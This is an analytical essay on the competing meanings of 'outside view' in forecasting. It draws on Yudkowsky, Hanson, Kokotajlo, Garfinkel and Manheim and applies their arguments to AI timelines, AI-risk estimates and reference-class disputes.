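Each of the answers below could go by the name "the outside view".

| Kind | Main input | AI able to replace the best AI researchers by the end of 2030? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Mathematical conjectures | About 2% |
| Trend extrapolation | A one-year time horizon, reached at the measured rate | Yes, between September 2028 and June 2030 |
| Deference | AI researchers in 2022 | Probably not |
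| Deference | The AI Futures Project in November 2026 | Yes, likely in 2027 |
| Generic prior | Laplace's rule from 1956 | About 5% |
| Generic prior | Laplace's rule from 2012 | About 21% |

The conjectures and Laplace's rule, which produce the low numbers, would give the same results if the best AI system still struggled to write a paragraph, because the only fact about AI they use, if any, is that nobody has succeeded yet. Davidson listed this as a weakness in 2021 and thought it made his near-term figures too high, since the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. In late 2026, with AI already speeding up AI research, the same omission probably makes the figures too low. The trend and the AI Futures Project do use evidence about current systems, which makes their answers more relevant to the next four years but also exposes them to mistakes in measurement and interpretation that a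 count of old conjectures avoids.

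## The case that running them together misleads

Critics of the broad use of "outside view" mostly accept that the original method works. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, his 2010 reply to Hanson and taw, Yudkowsky even grants that on some questions a forecaster should look up what happened last time and then stop thinking. He objects to people claiming the same authority on questions where nothing comparable has happened before.

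### Why a homework record is enough

Yudkowsky began with two real findings. Shoppers who were asked for highly specific plans for their Christmas shopping expected on average to finish more than a week before Christmas. Those asked only when they would finish expected to be done about four days before, but both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they said they usually did.

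He then made up a set of records to show why this kind of evidence is so good. In January a student plans to finish her homework 10 days before the deadline and finishes 1 day before. In February she plans 9 and manages 2, and in March she plans 9 and manages 1. Another student plans 8 and manages 2. There are 157 more cases like these, plus 121 in which asking students to picture the specifics only made them more optimistic. Then a new student turns up with this history:

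| Assignment | Planned finish (days before deadline) | Actual finish |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1 |
| Second | 9 | 1 |
| Third | 10 | 2 |
| New one | 8 | ? |

Yudkowsky's forecast is 1 day before the deadline. If the student protests that this time will be different, the forecaster offers a bet.

Even here, the forecaster has to choose whether to count finishing times or errors. Counting finishing times gives a forecast of about 1 day before the deadline. The student's past plans were wrong by 9, 8 and 8 days, and adding a similar delay to the new plan gives a finish more or less on the deadline. The choice hardly matters, because the two answers are only about a day apart, while the student's own forecast is off by about a week.

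The forecaster draws two conclusions from these records, and they need different evidence. A record of finishing times is enough to conclude that the student will finish about a day early. To conclude that it is safe to ignore the student's reasons for expecting something else, the forecaster also needs the record of failed plans and, ideally, the 121 cases in which thinking about specifics made things worse.

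Both conclusions also depend on the new assignment being similar to the old ones. Yudkowsky compared the new assignment to another ball drawn at random from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. The forecaster doesn't have to know what goes on in the student's head, as long as roughly the same things go on there each time.

One reader noticed that the bet could make earlier assignments a less reliable guide, because it gives the student a financial incentive to finish early that those assignments did not offer. Real homework also follows past records less closely than in Yudkowsky's example. Students in the fourth study by Buehler and colleagues finished days earlier than their own records suggested.

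### What is missing for self-improving AI

Yudkowsky applied the same exercise to Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every week or two. He asked what the data were and what would justify stopping there.

| What the forecaster needs | Homework | Self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Past outcomes | Finishing times for well over a hundred assignments | Doubling times for four growth modes, and so three speed-ups |
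| Past forecasts from the details, next to what happened | Students' plans and their results | None |
| Evidence that thinking about the details makes forecasts worse | 121 cases | None |
| A new case from the same barrel | One more assignment by the same student | A machine that improves itself, alongside animal brains, hunters, farmers and factories |

Yudkowsky found the projection from the growth modes interesting but didn't believe it, because the cases seemed too different. He objected more strongly to what he took to be Hanson's next step, which was to treat the estimate as final and suspect anyone who wanted to adjust it. Justifying that step would require a record showing that people who reasoned about the inner workings of earlier transitions did worse than people who extended the series. No such record exists, since nobody was publishing forecasts when farming began. So where Yudkowsky's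 post should give a reason for stopping at the estimate, he only lists the January homework example again.

The joke is mostly fair. Another reader thought the focus on homework was something of a caricature, because the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that simple statistical models generally beat experts on politics and foreign affairs. Political forecasting is closer to the AI question than homework is, but most of it concerns kinds of events that have happened many times, so Tetlock's finding doesn't change the last row of the table.

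### Reference class tennis

When no reference class is an obvious fit, each side can choose its own. Yudkowsky listed three classes that people could use for self-improving AI, including one he made up to show how easy that is.

| Who | Class | Other members | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs in a coming new world | Failed prophecies | Nothing much |
| Hanson | Jumps in the rate of growth | Brains, hunting, farming, industry | The whole economy speeds up enormously |
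| Yudkowsky | Changes in how design happens | The start of life, and the start of human design after billions of years of evolution | Anyone who predicts business as usual will look absurdly cautious |

Machine superintelligence resembles each class in some way. It does attract prophets, it could speed up growth, and it would be a new kind of designer. But nobody can tell which of these resemblances matters until they see what happens, and by then they no longer need the forecast. If a single AI improves itself explosively, people will say that it was like the origin of life and nothing like the invention of agriculture. If growth accelerates across the whole economy, they will say the reverse. If nothing happens, they will compare it to the prophecies in the Book of Daniel.

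The choice of reference class rarely matters much in forecasts about homework. A forecaster could use this student's essays, all of her assignments or her whole class's homework, and get much the same answer. With AI, the answers range from no change to an economy that doubles in weeks, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the reference class. Anyone defending a choice of reference class has to explain why, say, farming sped up growth and whether AI would do so for similar reasons, which is an argument about causes and therefore an inside view.

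A smaller example comes from the discussion under the post, where some participants argued about whether contacting aliens would be dangerous. One thought the obvious reference class was previous examples of contact. Another asked why the obvious outside view wasn't a trend line, with contact growing more peaceful as technology advances, which would make very advanced aliens very peaceful. The second participant said that in cases like these, people look for a class that supports what they already believe, and that calling it an "outside view" then hides the reasoning, good or bad, behind the choice.

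Yudkowsky preferred to stop playing reference class tennis and reason about causes, accepting that this would produce only weak, vague predictions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself explosively. In a later argument, a reader told him that this was just another way of winning at tennis, because he had put AI in the class of things best understood by ignoring past cases. Yudkowsky replied that by that logic bald is a hair colour. But the reader had a point, because reasoning from causes about technology that doesn't exist yet also has a track record, which Yudkowsky's 2010 post doesn't discuss.

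### Using "outside view" to end an argument

The "conversation-halter" of the title is Yudkowsky's name for a move that tries to cut off debate and implies that something is wrong with anyone who continues it. He thought people could sometimes justifiably stop arguing, for example if a replicated series of experiments directly addressed the question, or if the other side had offered no positive evidence for an improbable idea. They could also stop because they had run out of time, but then they should just say so. He thought taw and, in one post, Hanson had stopped without any such reason, and had treated further argument about AI as a symptom of pride, a wish to show off inside knowledge.

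Hanson replied that many sorts of argument tend to be weak, and that one can warn people about them without ending a conversation. He invited Yudkowsky to continue by defending the concepts his case relied on, "intelligence" and "self-improving". That meant explaining what detail these concepts left out, why it was safe to leave it out in this case, and how well other people had done when they reasoned with them.

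A third participant backed Hanson, saying that if Hanson thought Yudkowsky's concepts were poorly grounded, it was reasonable for him to predict that arguments built on them would not change his mind much, and even helpful to say which arguments might. Yudkowsky still disagreed. He said that letting people explore his arguments but making them lose face for relying on those arguments was not much better than forbidding them.

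Hanson seems to be right, at least about his own conduct. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually try to halt conversations, and Hanson's questions about "intelligence" were good ones. They also support his side better than the appeal to the outside view did, because they give a specific reason to distrust Yudkowsky's argument, which Yudkowsky could try to answer, whereas a general warning that people overrate inside views leaves him nothing to answer. The charge applies better to taw, who had dismissed the detailed arguments in advance.

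### How similar the cases have to be

Yudkowsky later proposed a rule for when a case is too unlike a reference class to belong to it. If the new case differs from the examples more than the examples differ from each other, the forecaster is making an analogy and should not call it an outside view. He had already applied this idea to a suggestion by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that advanced AI might be a tool that only gives advice, as Google Maps suggests a route without driving the car. Yudkowsky objected that Google Maps and the restaurant guide Yelp are far more like each other than either is like a strong AI.

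The rule works well when the members of a class are alike and the new case is clearly different, but it helps less when the members vary widely. Growing animal brains and an industrial economy have so little in common that a self-improving AI may be no further from either than they are from each other, in which case Hanson's class satisfies the rule. The class would still be a poor guide, because its members differ so much that they are weak evidence about the next one. The forecaster should show this by giving a wide range, and Hanson's three speed-ups already span one, from about 57 to about 270 times.

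Applying the rule also takes a judgment about which differences count. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that even predicting this year's Christmas shopping from the last ten years' requires judging that the years are alike, though that judgment is much easier than any about AI. So the same-barrel test probably marks a difference of degree, though a large one, and Yudkowsky's examples of good practice are near the easy end. He said that when successful forecasters extrapolate, they take a line that has been straight for 20 years, extend it by another five, and allow for the chance that something interrupts it. They don't pick five historical events with the same outcome and conclude that a sixth will follow.

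### Kokotajlo's three harms

By the time Kokotajlo wrote *Taboo "Outside View"*, people were using the term for so many things that he thought it was doing more harm than good. He opened with someone's remark that, because no one has ever seen an AGI takeoff (the rapid climb of AI past human abilities), any attempt to understand one has to use the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, because an outside view in the original sense requires counting past takeoffs, and there are none. The speaker presumably meant something like "general considerations", which people fall back on when they have no past cases.

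His first complaint is that listeners can't tell how a forecaster reached a conclusion. When people told him that something seemed unlikely "on the outside view", he would ask what they meant. Sometimes they had a reference class and a dataset, and sometimes they just thought the idea sounded weird. A listener needs to know which it was to check the claim. She would check a dataset by looking for missing cases, a survey by asking who answered it and when, and a feeling of weirdness by asking whether such feelings have been useful before.

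The second argument is about how people combine forecasts. Kokotajlo had noticed that people, including himself, would work out some "outside view" figures, add some "inside view" figures if they felt expert enough, and average them all using weights chosen by intuition. Suppose a forecaster takes three outside views of whether AI will be able to replace the best AI researchers by the end of 2030. She gets 2% from the mathematical conjectures, 5% from Laplace's rule counting from 1956, and 21% from the same rule counting from 2012. These average about 9%, while her own estimate, from her reading of the technology, is 80%.

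| Weight on the outside views | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| 80% | 23% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 20% | 66% |

The result depends mainly on the weight, for which she has no evidence.

Kokotajlo says that this procedure is neither what Tetlock advises nor the lesson of the forecasting tournaments. Tetlock usually advises starting from a base rate and then adjusting it for the particulars of the case. The contrast is a little less sharp than Kokotajlo suggests, because people also choose the size of the adjustment by judgment, and moving from 9% to 45% is the same arithmetic under either description. Tetlock's version adds a starting point that came from counting cases. If "outside view" can mean a hunch, the forecaster loses that starting point and is averaging one intuition with another.

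Kokotajlo's last complaint is that the good reputation of reference class forecasting is "illicitly transferred" to other methods. Written out, the reasoning he objects to goes something like this:

1. People who take the outside view forecast better than people who rely on the details of the case.
2. Marking a claim down because it sounds like science fiction is taking the outside view.
3. So people who mark claims down because they sound like science fiction forecast better than people who rely on the details.

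The phrase changes meaning between the first line and the second. In the first it means using the statistics of similar past cases, which is roughly what the psychologists studied. In the second it means anything that people now call an outside view. Keeping to one meaning throughout breaks the argument either way:

| Meaning of "outside view" | Line 1 | Line 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Using the statistics of similar cases | Has support, at least for ordinary tasks | False, because nobody counted any cases |
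| Anything people call an outside view | Unsupported, because the experiments didn't test most of these things | True |

Few people explicitly argue that studies of late homework justify discounting strange claims. More often, someone says "on the outside view" and the audience remembers that outside views are supposed to be better. Discounting strange claims might still work very well, but people who rely on it need evidence about strange claims, which the homework studies don't provide.

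Kokotajlo gives bias correction as another example. People say that there is a bias towards expecting AI soon, so they will follow the outside view and push their date back a bit. They choose the size of the push by intuition and don't look for biases in the other direction. A forecaster with a reference class would calculate the correction from data. The thesis students in the 1994 study expected to take 33.9 days and took 55.5, so a forecaster correcting the next group's estimates would multiply them by about 1.6. Someone who felt that things take twice as long as people expect would have said 68 days, and would on average have been wrong by 12 days in the other direction. That is still closer than the students' own estimate of 34, so rough corrections have some value, but for AI timelines there are no completed cases to check the factor against.

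Kokotajlo gives typical remarks without saying who made them, so it is hard to tell how common these harms are. But one later reviewer, who still uses both terms and finds them helpful, agreed with him that in one prominent case, calling Hanson's growth-mode argument an outside view made the reasoning sound stronger than it was.

### Hubinger's "inside view"

The term "inside view" causes the same trouble, as Kokotajlo found in a later exchange with Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. Hubinger had called his main reason for a decision his "inside view" and listed more general considerations below it. Kokotajlo suggested that "real reason" would be clearer.

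Hubinger disagreed. He said his real reason in this case happened to be his inside view, but he wasn't using "inside view" to mean "real reason". He had thought "inside view" originally meant any method other than reference class forecasting, and he said he didn't use "outside view" at all.

Hubinger's definition of "inside view" is broader than it looks, because it includes any method other than reference class forecasting. Someone who adopts the average answer from a survey of experts is therefore taking an inside view by that definition, but an outside view according to Kokotajlo's list of how people use the term. Kahneman and Lovallo would probably have said she is taking neither, since she isn't thinking through the details of the case or counting similar ones.

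Kokotajlo mainly worried that readers would wrongly take the planning-fallacy experiments to show that Hubinger should trust his "inside view" reason less than the general considerations below it. The experiments don't show this, because Hubinger wasn't predicting when he would finish a project. Kokotajlo also guessed that Hubinger might have wanted to convey something extra, perhaps that the reason was controversial and that he wasn't going to argue for it there. If so, Kokotajlo said, it hadn't come across to him. The two could not settle what the term added to the sentence, even though both had thought about it and one had written the standard catalogue of its meanings.

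### Two recent disputes

The confusion has lasted into 2026. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog argued, in *against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, that misaligned AI has about a 2.6% chance of killing or disempowering everyone. He got there by multiplying the chances that five things all go wrong:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

He acknowledged that several people he respects give much higher figures, some around a third. Part of his response was that "if we take the outside view on each step", many of the steps are very uncertain, so the answer will probably still be close to his. He seems to have meant that when people are unsure about a step, they should give it a middling probability. He can't have meant counting past cases, because there are none for a step such as solving alignment after the default methods have failed. He also wasn't deferring to anyone,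 because he discusses deference separately and deferring would have raised his estimate.

If someone gives every step 50%, the number of steps decides the answer: 25% for two steps, 3% for five and 0.1% for ten. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (Harms, 2026) shows that splitting a question into steps can also push the estimate of catastrophe up. Someone who asks whether humanity will survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years, and answers 99% each time because that feels like a reasonable outside view, ends up with a 63% chance of catastrophe. Harms, who works on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that splitting a scenario into stages is itself a kind of inside view, and that nobody who has done so can sensibly fall back on outside-view methods, "whatever that means". Bentham's Bulldog gives separate reasons for each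 of the five numbers behind his 2.6%, so that estimate doesn't depend on the phrase "outside view". But his answer to the people who disagree with him does, and it's not clear that the phrase stands for any method at all.

The argument over "normal technology" is the opposite case, a dispute about reference classes that makes little use of the term "outside view". In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the essay "AI as Normal Technology", which compares AI with electricity and the internet and expects its effects to spread over decades. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, summarised them as placing AI in the lineage of electricity, the car and the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) reads them the same way and criticises them, calling their choice of reference class the deeper issue. It argues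 that earlier technologies helped people think, whereas AI imitates thinking, so it may belong in a new category.

The two sides also disagree about what to compare AI adoption with. Narayanan and Kapoor compared it with the adoption of personal computers. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of its mass-market launch, against 20% within three years for PCs, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The critic would rather compare it with social media, search and smartphones, which caught on within years. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) objects to another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, the slow spread of hospital software for predicting sepsis, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. That finding is compatible with the adoption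 figures above.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected this reading in their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), which says they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal and putting AI in the normal group. Their core claim is about causes. They say AI affects society only after companies turn it into products, people learn to use them and institutions adapt, and that an AI can't remove those delays by improving its own design. On this account, electricity illustrates the delays rather than supplying a base rate. But they also say people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, so it is easy to see why readers thought they were proposing a reference class.

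Whether Narayanan and Kapoor are arguing from a class or from causes affects what would count against them. If they were arguing from a class, a critic could ask how many general-purpose technologies there have been and whether they all took decades. Since they are arguing from causes, a critic would do better to ask whether the same delays apply to AI. Doctors who consult ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals are some evidence that they don't always. Clearing this up wouldn't end the dispute, though. The AI Futures Project did argue about causes, chiefly a loop of self-improvement that it expected within two to ten years, and Narayanan and Kapoor still felt that the reply mostly didn't address their argument. Neither side was trying to halt the conversation, and Narayanan and Kapoor said they had taken part in eight to ten moderated discussions over the previous year.

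*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) found a similar clash of reference classes after using language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI risk. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks people overstate the danger, argued that people have always found countermeasures to new breakthroughs. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that controlling superintelligence is impossible in the long run, relied on the premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. The paper traced the disagreement to different forecasts and beliefs about causes, including how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. People had time to respond to all the past breakthroughs LeCun cites, but Yampolskiy's main point is that they would not get a second chance with superintelligence.

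## The case that they are one kind of reasoning

Someone can think that counting cases, extending trends and trusting experts are all one kind of reasoning, and still accept that studies of late homework are no evidence for discounting strange claims. Hanson held a view of this kind in 2010, and some of Kokotajlo's readers later defended it more fully.

### Hanson's scale

In his reply to *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson agreed that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. He thought a forecast's place on it depends on its abstractions, the categories the forecaster uses to describe the case. Outside views tend to use "surface" features widely known to be useful, while inside views use more internal features and longer chains of inference.

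The number of days a student took to write her last essay is a surface feature, because anyone can check it with a calendar. Yudkowsky relied on deeper concepts, "intelligence" and "self-improvement", which summarise what goes on inside a mind or a machine. People disagree about how to measure them.

Long chains of reasoning are risky because errors accumulate. If an argument has five independent steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 59%. But a one-step argument is also unreliable if its step is weak.

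A scale has room for in-between cases such as Cotra's timelines model. One of Kokotajlo's readers suggested that "outside view" is always relative to the conversation. If people are discussing how a computer chip works, someone who brings up Moore's law is taking a more outside view. If they are already extrapolating world economic growth to a singularity this century, the more outside view is that we are unlikely to be living at the most important time in history. Each move outwards brings in a wider range of evidence, which may be less relevant.

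Yudkowsky asked Hanson what was supposed to happen after somebody said "my abstractions are closer to the surface than yours", and whether that person just won. Hanson answered that they should compare the abstractions' track records. This is sensible, but it shows that his scale combines how easy a feature is to observe with how useful it has proved. These go together for homework but not for growth modes, because historians can estimate the doubling times but nobody has a record of forecasting from them.

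### Garfinkel's definition

The fullest defence came from Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, in a comment on Kokotajlo's post. He said that by an outside view he basically meant statistical reasoning, or reasoning from a reference class. He thought it might be even better to define it negatively, as reasoning that doesn't substantially involve "logical deduction or causal models of the phenomenon in question".

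Most of Kokotajlo's list fits this, once each method has a class to go with it.

| Method | Class | What the forecaster assumes about the class |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Similar past cases | This case will go roughly as they did |
| Trend extrapolation | Long-running trends | They don't usually end abruptly |
| Deference to experts | Claims that experts in the field reject | The experts are usually right |
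| Anti-weirdness heuristic | Claims that sound weird | They are usually wrong |

This scheme is attractive partly because somebody could check every assumption in the last column. Garfinkel gave the example of extending a 20-year trend by five years because trends that have been stable for 20 years are typically stable for another five. A sceptic could collect some 20-year trends and count how many continued for another five.

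These methods use the reference class differently, though. In arguments from similar cases or from the weirdness of a claim, the base rate is the forecast. When someone extrapolates a trend, the base rate only indicates how much to trust the extrapolation. If nine in ten long-running trends lasted another five years, that would be a reason to put roughly a 90% chance on METR's time horizons continuing to double as before, but the forecast of a one-year horizon by September 2028 would still come from METR's measurements. Similarly, when someone defers to experts, the experts' record indicates how much to trust them, but the forecast is the experts' opinion. So all of these methods use a reference class to justify believing a forecast, but not all of them use it to produce the forecast.

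Garfinkel illustrates the anti-weirdness heuristic with a stranger in the street handing out a flyer, which claims that the US government can treat cancer with entangled particles but that political elites are hoarding them. A physicist might reject this by thinking about entanglement, and an economist by thinking about how hard such a secret would be to keep. Garfinkel's reader instead just reasons that virtually all really weird claims on random flyers are false.

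That reasoning works for the flyer, but the class combines two features, a weird claim and its appearance on a flyer, and the weirdness may matter less. Equally strange claims about entanglement appear in physics journals, and many of them are true. Anyone who applies the heuristic to AI has to decide whether an AI researcher's warning belongs with the flyers or with the journal articles, which have very different base rates of being true. Garfinkel himself doubted that Tetlock's forecasting research was strong evidence for using weirdness this way, because he imagined that the participants almost never did so.

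He left out one item on Kokotajlo's list, averaging several methods with intuitive weights. It arguably fits the negative definition, depending on where the weights come from, but it doesn't draw on a class of cases. He also thought it belonged on a different level, presumably because it combines other methods' forecasts.

### Why group them at all

Kokotajlo had expected a reply like this. In *Taboo "Outside View"* he granted that the expanded meanings might have an underlying pattern, but said "it's easy to see patterns everywhere if you squint". He bet he could shuffle the items on his two lists into new lists that were at least as principled. He later added that there was no good evidence that whatever tied the items together mattered for getting things right.

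Garfinkel's main answer was that intellectuals are often bad at causal reasoning about complex social questions, and are biased towards it anyway because it lets them show off knowledge and interesting models. Statistical arguments are less satisfying to make and force them to admit how little they can predict. Someone who gives up a poor outside view may replace it with a worse inside view, so an outside view can be an improvement without being very reliable.

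This makes the category useful in practice. Another reader, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, described the outside view as ordinary Bayesian reasoning that deliberately ignores some evidence to compensate for "flawed cognitive machinery". All four rows of the table fit this description. For example, the planner ignores her plan, and the reader of the flyer ignores what he knows about physics, because they don't trust themselves to reason well from it.

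Garfinkel also had an answer to reference class tennis. Forecasters in Tetlock's tournaments could have chosen many different classes for almost any political event and had no clear rule for picking one, but the problem turned out to be manageable. He allowed that it could be far worse for other kinds of questions. Questions about AI are probably among them, as the clash between taw's forecast and Hanson's suggests.

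When Kokotajlo asked for evidence that people underrate everything on the list, and not just reference classes, Garfinkel pointed out that one could equally ask for evidence that people overrate it, and neither had much evidence. But Garfinkel accepted that the category can't settle a particular dispute. He thought the conversation would probably be horrible if somebody based their AI timelines on an expert survey and defended them by saying that outside views beat inside views. In his view, the people involved should discuss when it makes sense to defer to experts, and whether this is such a case.

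A more modest version of the unity claim comes from the reviewer who agreed with Kokotajlo about Hanson's growth modes but kept both terms. The reviewer was writing for LessWrong's 2021 Review, in which forum members reassessed that year's posts. According to the reviewer, the methods on the "outside" list rely on patterns and the general shape of things, while those on the "inside" list rely on mechanisms and specific claims about how things work. The reviewer didn't think that either was better, that science had endorsed the outside list, or that a question had only one outside view. *Noise*, which Kahneman later wrote with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, makes a similar distinction, sometimes using "statistical thinking" and "causal thinking" in place of outside and inside views.

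The pattern account has the advantage of showing how similar base rates and trends are. A commenter on another post described a base rate as the zeroth derivative of a series and a straight-line trend as the first. Suppose 10% of a city's buses ran late in one year, then 12%, 14% and 16% in the next three. Someone using the base rate assumes the level stays the same and forecasts the average, 13%. Someone using the trend assumes the rate of change stays the same and forecasts 18%. Both project a pattern without asking why the buses are late. Grouping the two together departs from the original meaning, which counted trends as part of the inside view, but it seems more natural for this example.

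### Insect-level intelligence

Garfinkel illustrated his view with an argument about AI that he had often heard a few years earlier:

1. AI systems now have about as much computing power as an insect's brain.
2. They also show roughly insect-level intelligence.
3. So human-level intelligence should arrive at about the time that computers match the human brain.
4. Computers may match the human brain pretty soon.

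One can examine this from the inside by asking what insect-level intelligence is and how to compare a program's behaviour with a bee's. Garfinkel thought there were many chances to go wrong, and that nobody had checked the argument closely. But he noticed that smart people had made the comparison before. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that AI had reached approximately insect-level intelligence in the 1970s. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in his book *Mind Children*, suggested that machines had only recently reached that level. In the 1990s another roboticist, Rodney Brooks, built a research programme around going from insect-level to human-level intelligence.

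These claims are hard to reconcile. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows about a million-fold in 40 years, so computers that matched insects in the 1970s would have been far beyond them by the 2010s. Garfinkel concluded that people had given too little weight to a reference class. He described it as smart people looking at AI systems and forming the impression that the systems were as intelligent as insects, and he could use it without knowing anything about insects.

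Another commenter disputed the history. To this commenter, Bostrom's remark looked like a throwaway quip in which "insect-level" meant "pretty dumb". Bostrom gave no evidence that the systems of the 1970s were competent at anything, and he moved on in the next sentence. He was discussing neural networks and genetic algorithms, which needed far more computing power than anyone then had, so those systems could not plausibly have matched an insect. Moravec had elsewhere used the phrase for particular behaviours, such as following a scent trail or flying towards a light. The commenter would have worried more if earlier researchers had carefully compared a machine with an insect, as a recent study of bee vision had tried to do, and found them equal.

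Garfinkel conceded that he hadn't considered that Bostrom might have been joking, and that Moravec's discussion was brief. Brooks was serious and seems to have compared his robots with insects mainly on walking and avoiding obstacles, but Garfinkel remembered him claiming only that the robots showed important aspects of insect intelligence or fell just short of it. Garfinkel now thought that the more rigorous the modern comparisons became, the less the old ones counted against them. He still thought the reference class had been relevant a few years earlier, when the version of the claim he had heard rested on fuzzy analogies. The commenter partly agreed, and admitted that their sense that simulated robots had caught up with insects came from fuzzy impressions of how they moved, plus some YouTube videos and book chapters.

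So the class had shrunk from three members to perhaps one and a half. It still gave a reason for caution, but it didn't provide anything like a base rate. The caution also applied to only one argument for short timelines. AI has since advanced fast enough to make short timelines look much more plausible than they did in 2021, but that doesn't make the insect comparison a good argument for them.

Garfinkel and his critic decided how much weight to give the reference class by asking how each earlier claim had come about. People can make the same claim as a quip or after a careful experiment, but the reasons it might be wrong are different. Garfinkel's definition allows this kind of reasoning because it rules out only causal models of the thing being predicted, which here is AI. He and his critic were using a causal model of the people making the claims.

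### Whether anything fails to fit

Almost any inference belongs to some class if the class is described loosely enough. Kokotajlo gave the first Moon landing as an example of something people achieved by modelling how things work rather than by consulting reference classes. A determined defender of the view that they are one kind of reasoning could reply that the engineers' calculations belonged to the class of calculations from Newton's laws, which have an excellent record. But that would make every inside view with a good record an outside view too, which removes the distinction between them.

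Garfinkel's negative definition excludes the engineers' reasoning, because they used a causal model of the rocket. But on its own, it counts any number that pops into someone's head as an outside view. Requiring both halves of his definition gives more sensible results.

| Reasoning | Does it draw on a class of cases? | Does it avoid a causal model of the thing predicted? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting how long other curriculum teams took | Yes | Yes |
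| Calculating a route to the Moon | Only if described very loosely | No |
| A raw hunch | No, unless intuition counts as unconscious pattern-matching | Yes |
| Laplace's rule | Only if each past year counts as a case | Yes |
| Deferring to the AI Futures Project | Yes, if the class is past forecasts by similar people | The person deferring does, but the forecasters don't |

It is therefore doubtful that generic priors belong to this kind of reasoning, and deference is an odd fit. People who adopt someone else's forecast avoid errors in building their own causal model, but they accept the results of another person's model, including any mistakes in it. Deferring to Fox's written estimate for the curriculum, for example, would have been an outside view by Garfinkel's definition, but it would have repeated Fox's planning fallacy.

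### Choosing a class takes a model

David Manheim, a superforecaster (one of the best performers in Tetlock's tournaments), raises a more basic difficulty in *Multitudinous outside views* (2020). To pick similar cases, a forecaster must already have some idea of which similarities matter, and that idea comes from a model of the world. If so, the outside view starts to look like "inside-views all the way down".

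He asked what Tesla's share price would be in six months. For 90% of the previous year it had been between $200 and $1,000, but it was $1,800 when he was writing, so that range was useless. The set of all shares seemed a worse guide, and the set of car makers worse still. He also considered companies whose shares cost more than 900 times their annual earnings per share, and shares that had risen ninefold in a year, but few shares had risen that much and those were nothing like Tesla. There are many other classes to try, since even 20 companies can form more than a million different groups.

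Manheim solved this by looking at the options market. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, so what traders pay for it reflects how far they expect the share to move. He recalls that in the forecasting tournament, some superforecasters built their own models from historical share prices while he based his forecasts on option prices, and that his scores were far better. By Garfinkel's definition this is still an outside view, because Manheim was deferring to the market. But his reason for deferring was a theory of how markets use information.

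A forecaster without options prices could start from the theory that share prices follow a random walk, in which each day's percentage change is unpredictable. Past prices are then useful only for estimating volatility, or how much the price tends to move. Suppose Tesla's price is equally likely to rise or fall from $1,800, and similar companies have an annual volatility of 60%. There is then about a two-thirds chance that the price in six months will be between roughly $1,180 and $2,750. If a different class of companies has a volatility of 80%, the range widens to between $1,020 and $3,170. The choice of class still matters, but much less than when the forecaster was choosing between classes of prices. Manheim makes the same general point, that the choice of class is not nearly as critical once one has a useful model.

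His other main example is how long Kim Jong-un will live. Kim was then about 37, and life expectancy for North Korean men was 68, which is too low for someone who has already survived to 37. Kim's father lived to 70, his grandfather to 82, and his half-brother only to his mid-forties. But the half-brother was poisoned, so his death is little guide to Kim's health, though it may be evidence that belonging to that family is dangerous. Perhaps dictators are a better reference class, or dictators of small countries. Manheim keeps narrowing the class until it contains only dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his nuclear programme, and Kim is its only member.

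Each of these classes reflects a theory of what might kill Kim. A demographer would think of illness and old age, while a political scientist would think of coups and invasions. Forecasters had a similar disagreement about whether Ghislaine Maxwell, who was in jail awaiting trial, would be alive at the start of 2021. One began with the death rate for 58-year-old American women, about 0.3%, and thought it implausible that the evidence could raise this 33-fold to 10%. Another thought mortality tables were the wrong place to start because most of the risk to her didn't come from natural causes. More data on 58-year-old women wouldn't have helped them agree, because they disagreed about what might kill her.

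Garfinkel met this problem in his own essay on democracy, which he admitted had arguably leaned too hard on one way of defining a reference class. Democracy looks like a brief exception if the class is all of recorded history, but normal if the class is rich industrial countries. The essay also suggests that industrialisation may have helped democracy spread, and that automation could reverse this by making labour less valuable. That is a causal reason to doubt that the industrial period is the right guide to the future.

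Manheim's argument shows that every outside view depends on some causal beliefs, but it doesn't show that the two views are the same. Kahneman needed to believe that curriculum teams are alike in ways that affect how long they take, but he didn't need to know which chapters would cause trouble or who would quit. He used his causal beliefs to choose the cases, and the estimate of seven to ten years came from how long those cases had taken. Someone taking an inside view would have tried to work out the time from the causes themselves, chapter by chapter. Manheim says that the outside view is relatively easy to find for most questions, and he expects forecasters in difficult areas to do best by combining causal understanding with reference classes.

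The remaining difference, as Hanson said, is one of degree. Forecasts vary in how much they draw on past cases and how much on a theory of the present one. This is still worth tracking, because forecasts that lean on past cases go wrong when the causes change and the forecaster doesn't notice. Garfinkel gave the slow early reaction to COVID-19 as an example of trusting an outside view too much. The obvious reference class in March 2020 was the new infectious diseases of the previous decade, none of which had shut down the world economy. Manheim thought this was clearly the wrong class, and that finding a better one required an epidemiological model of how the virus spread and what control measures could do about it.

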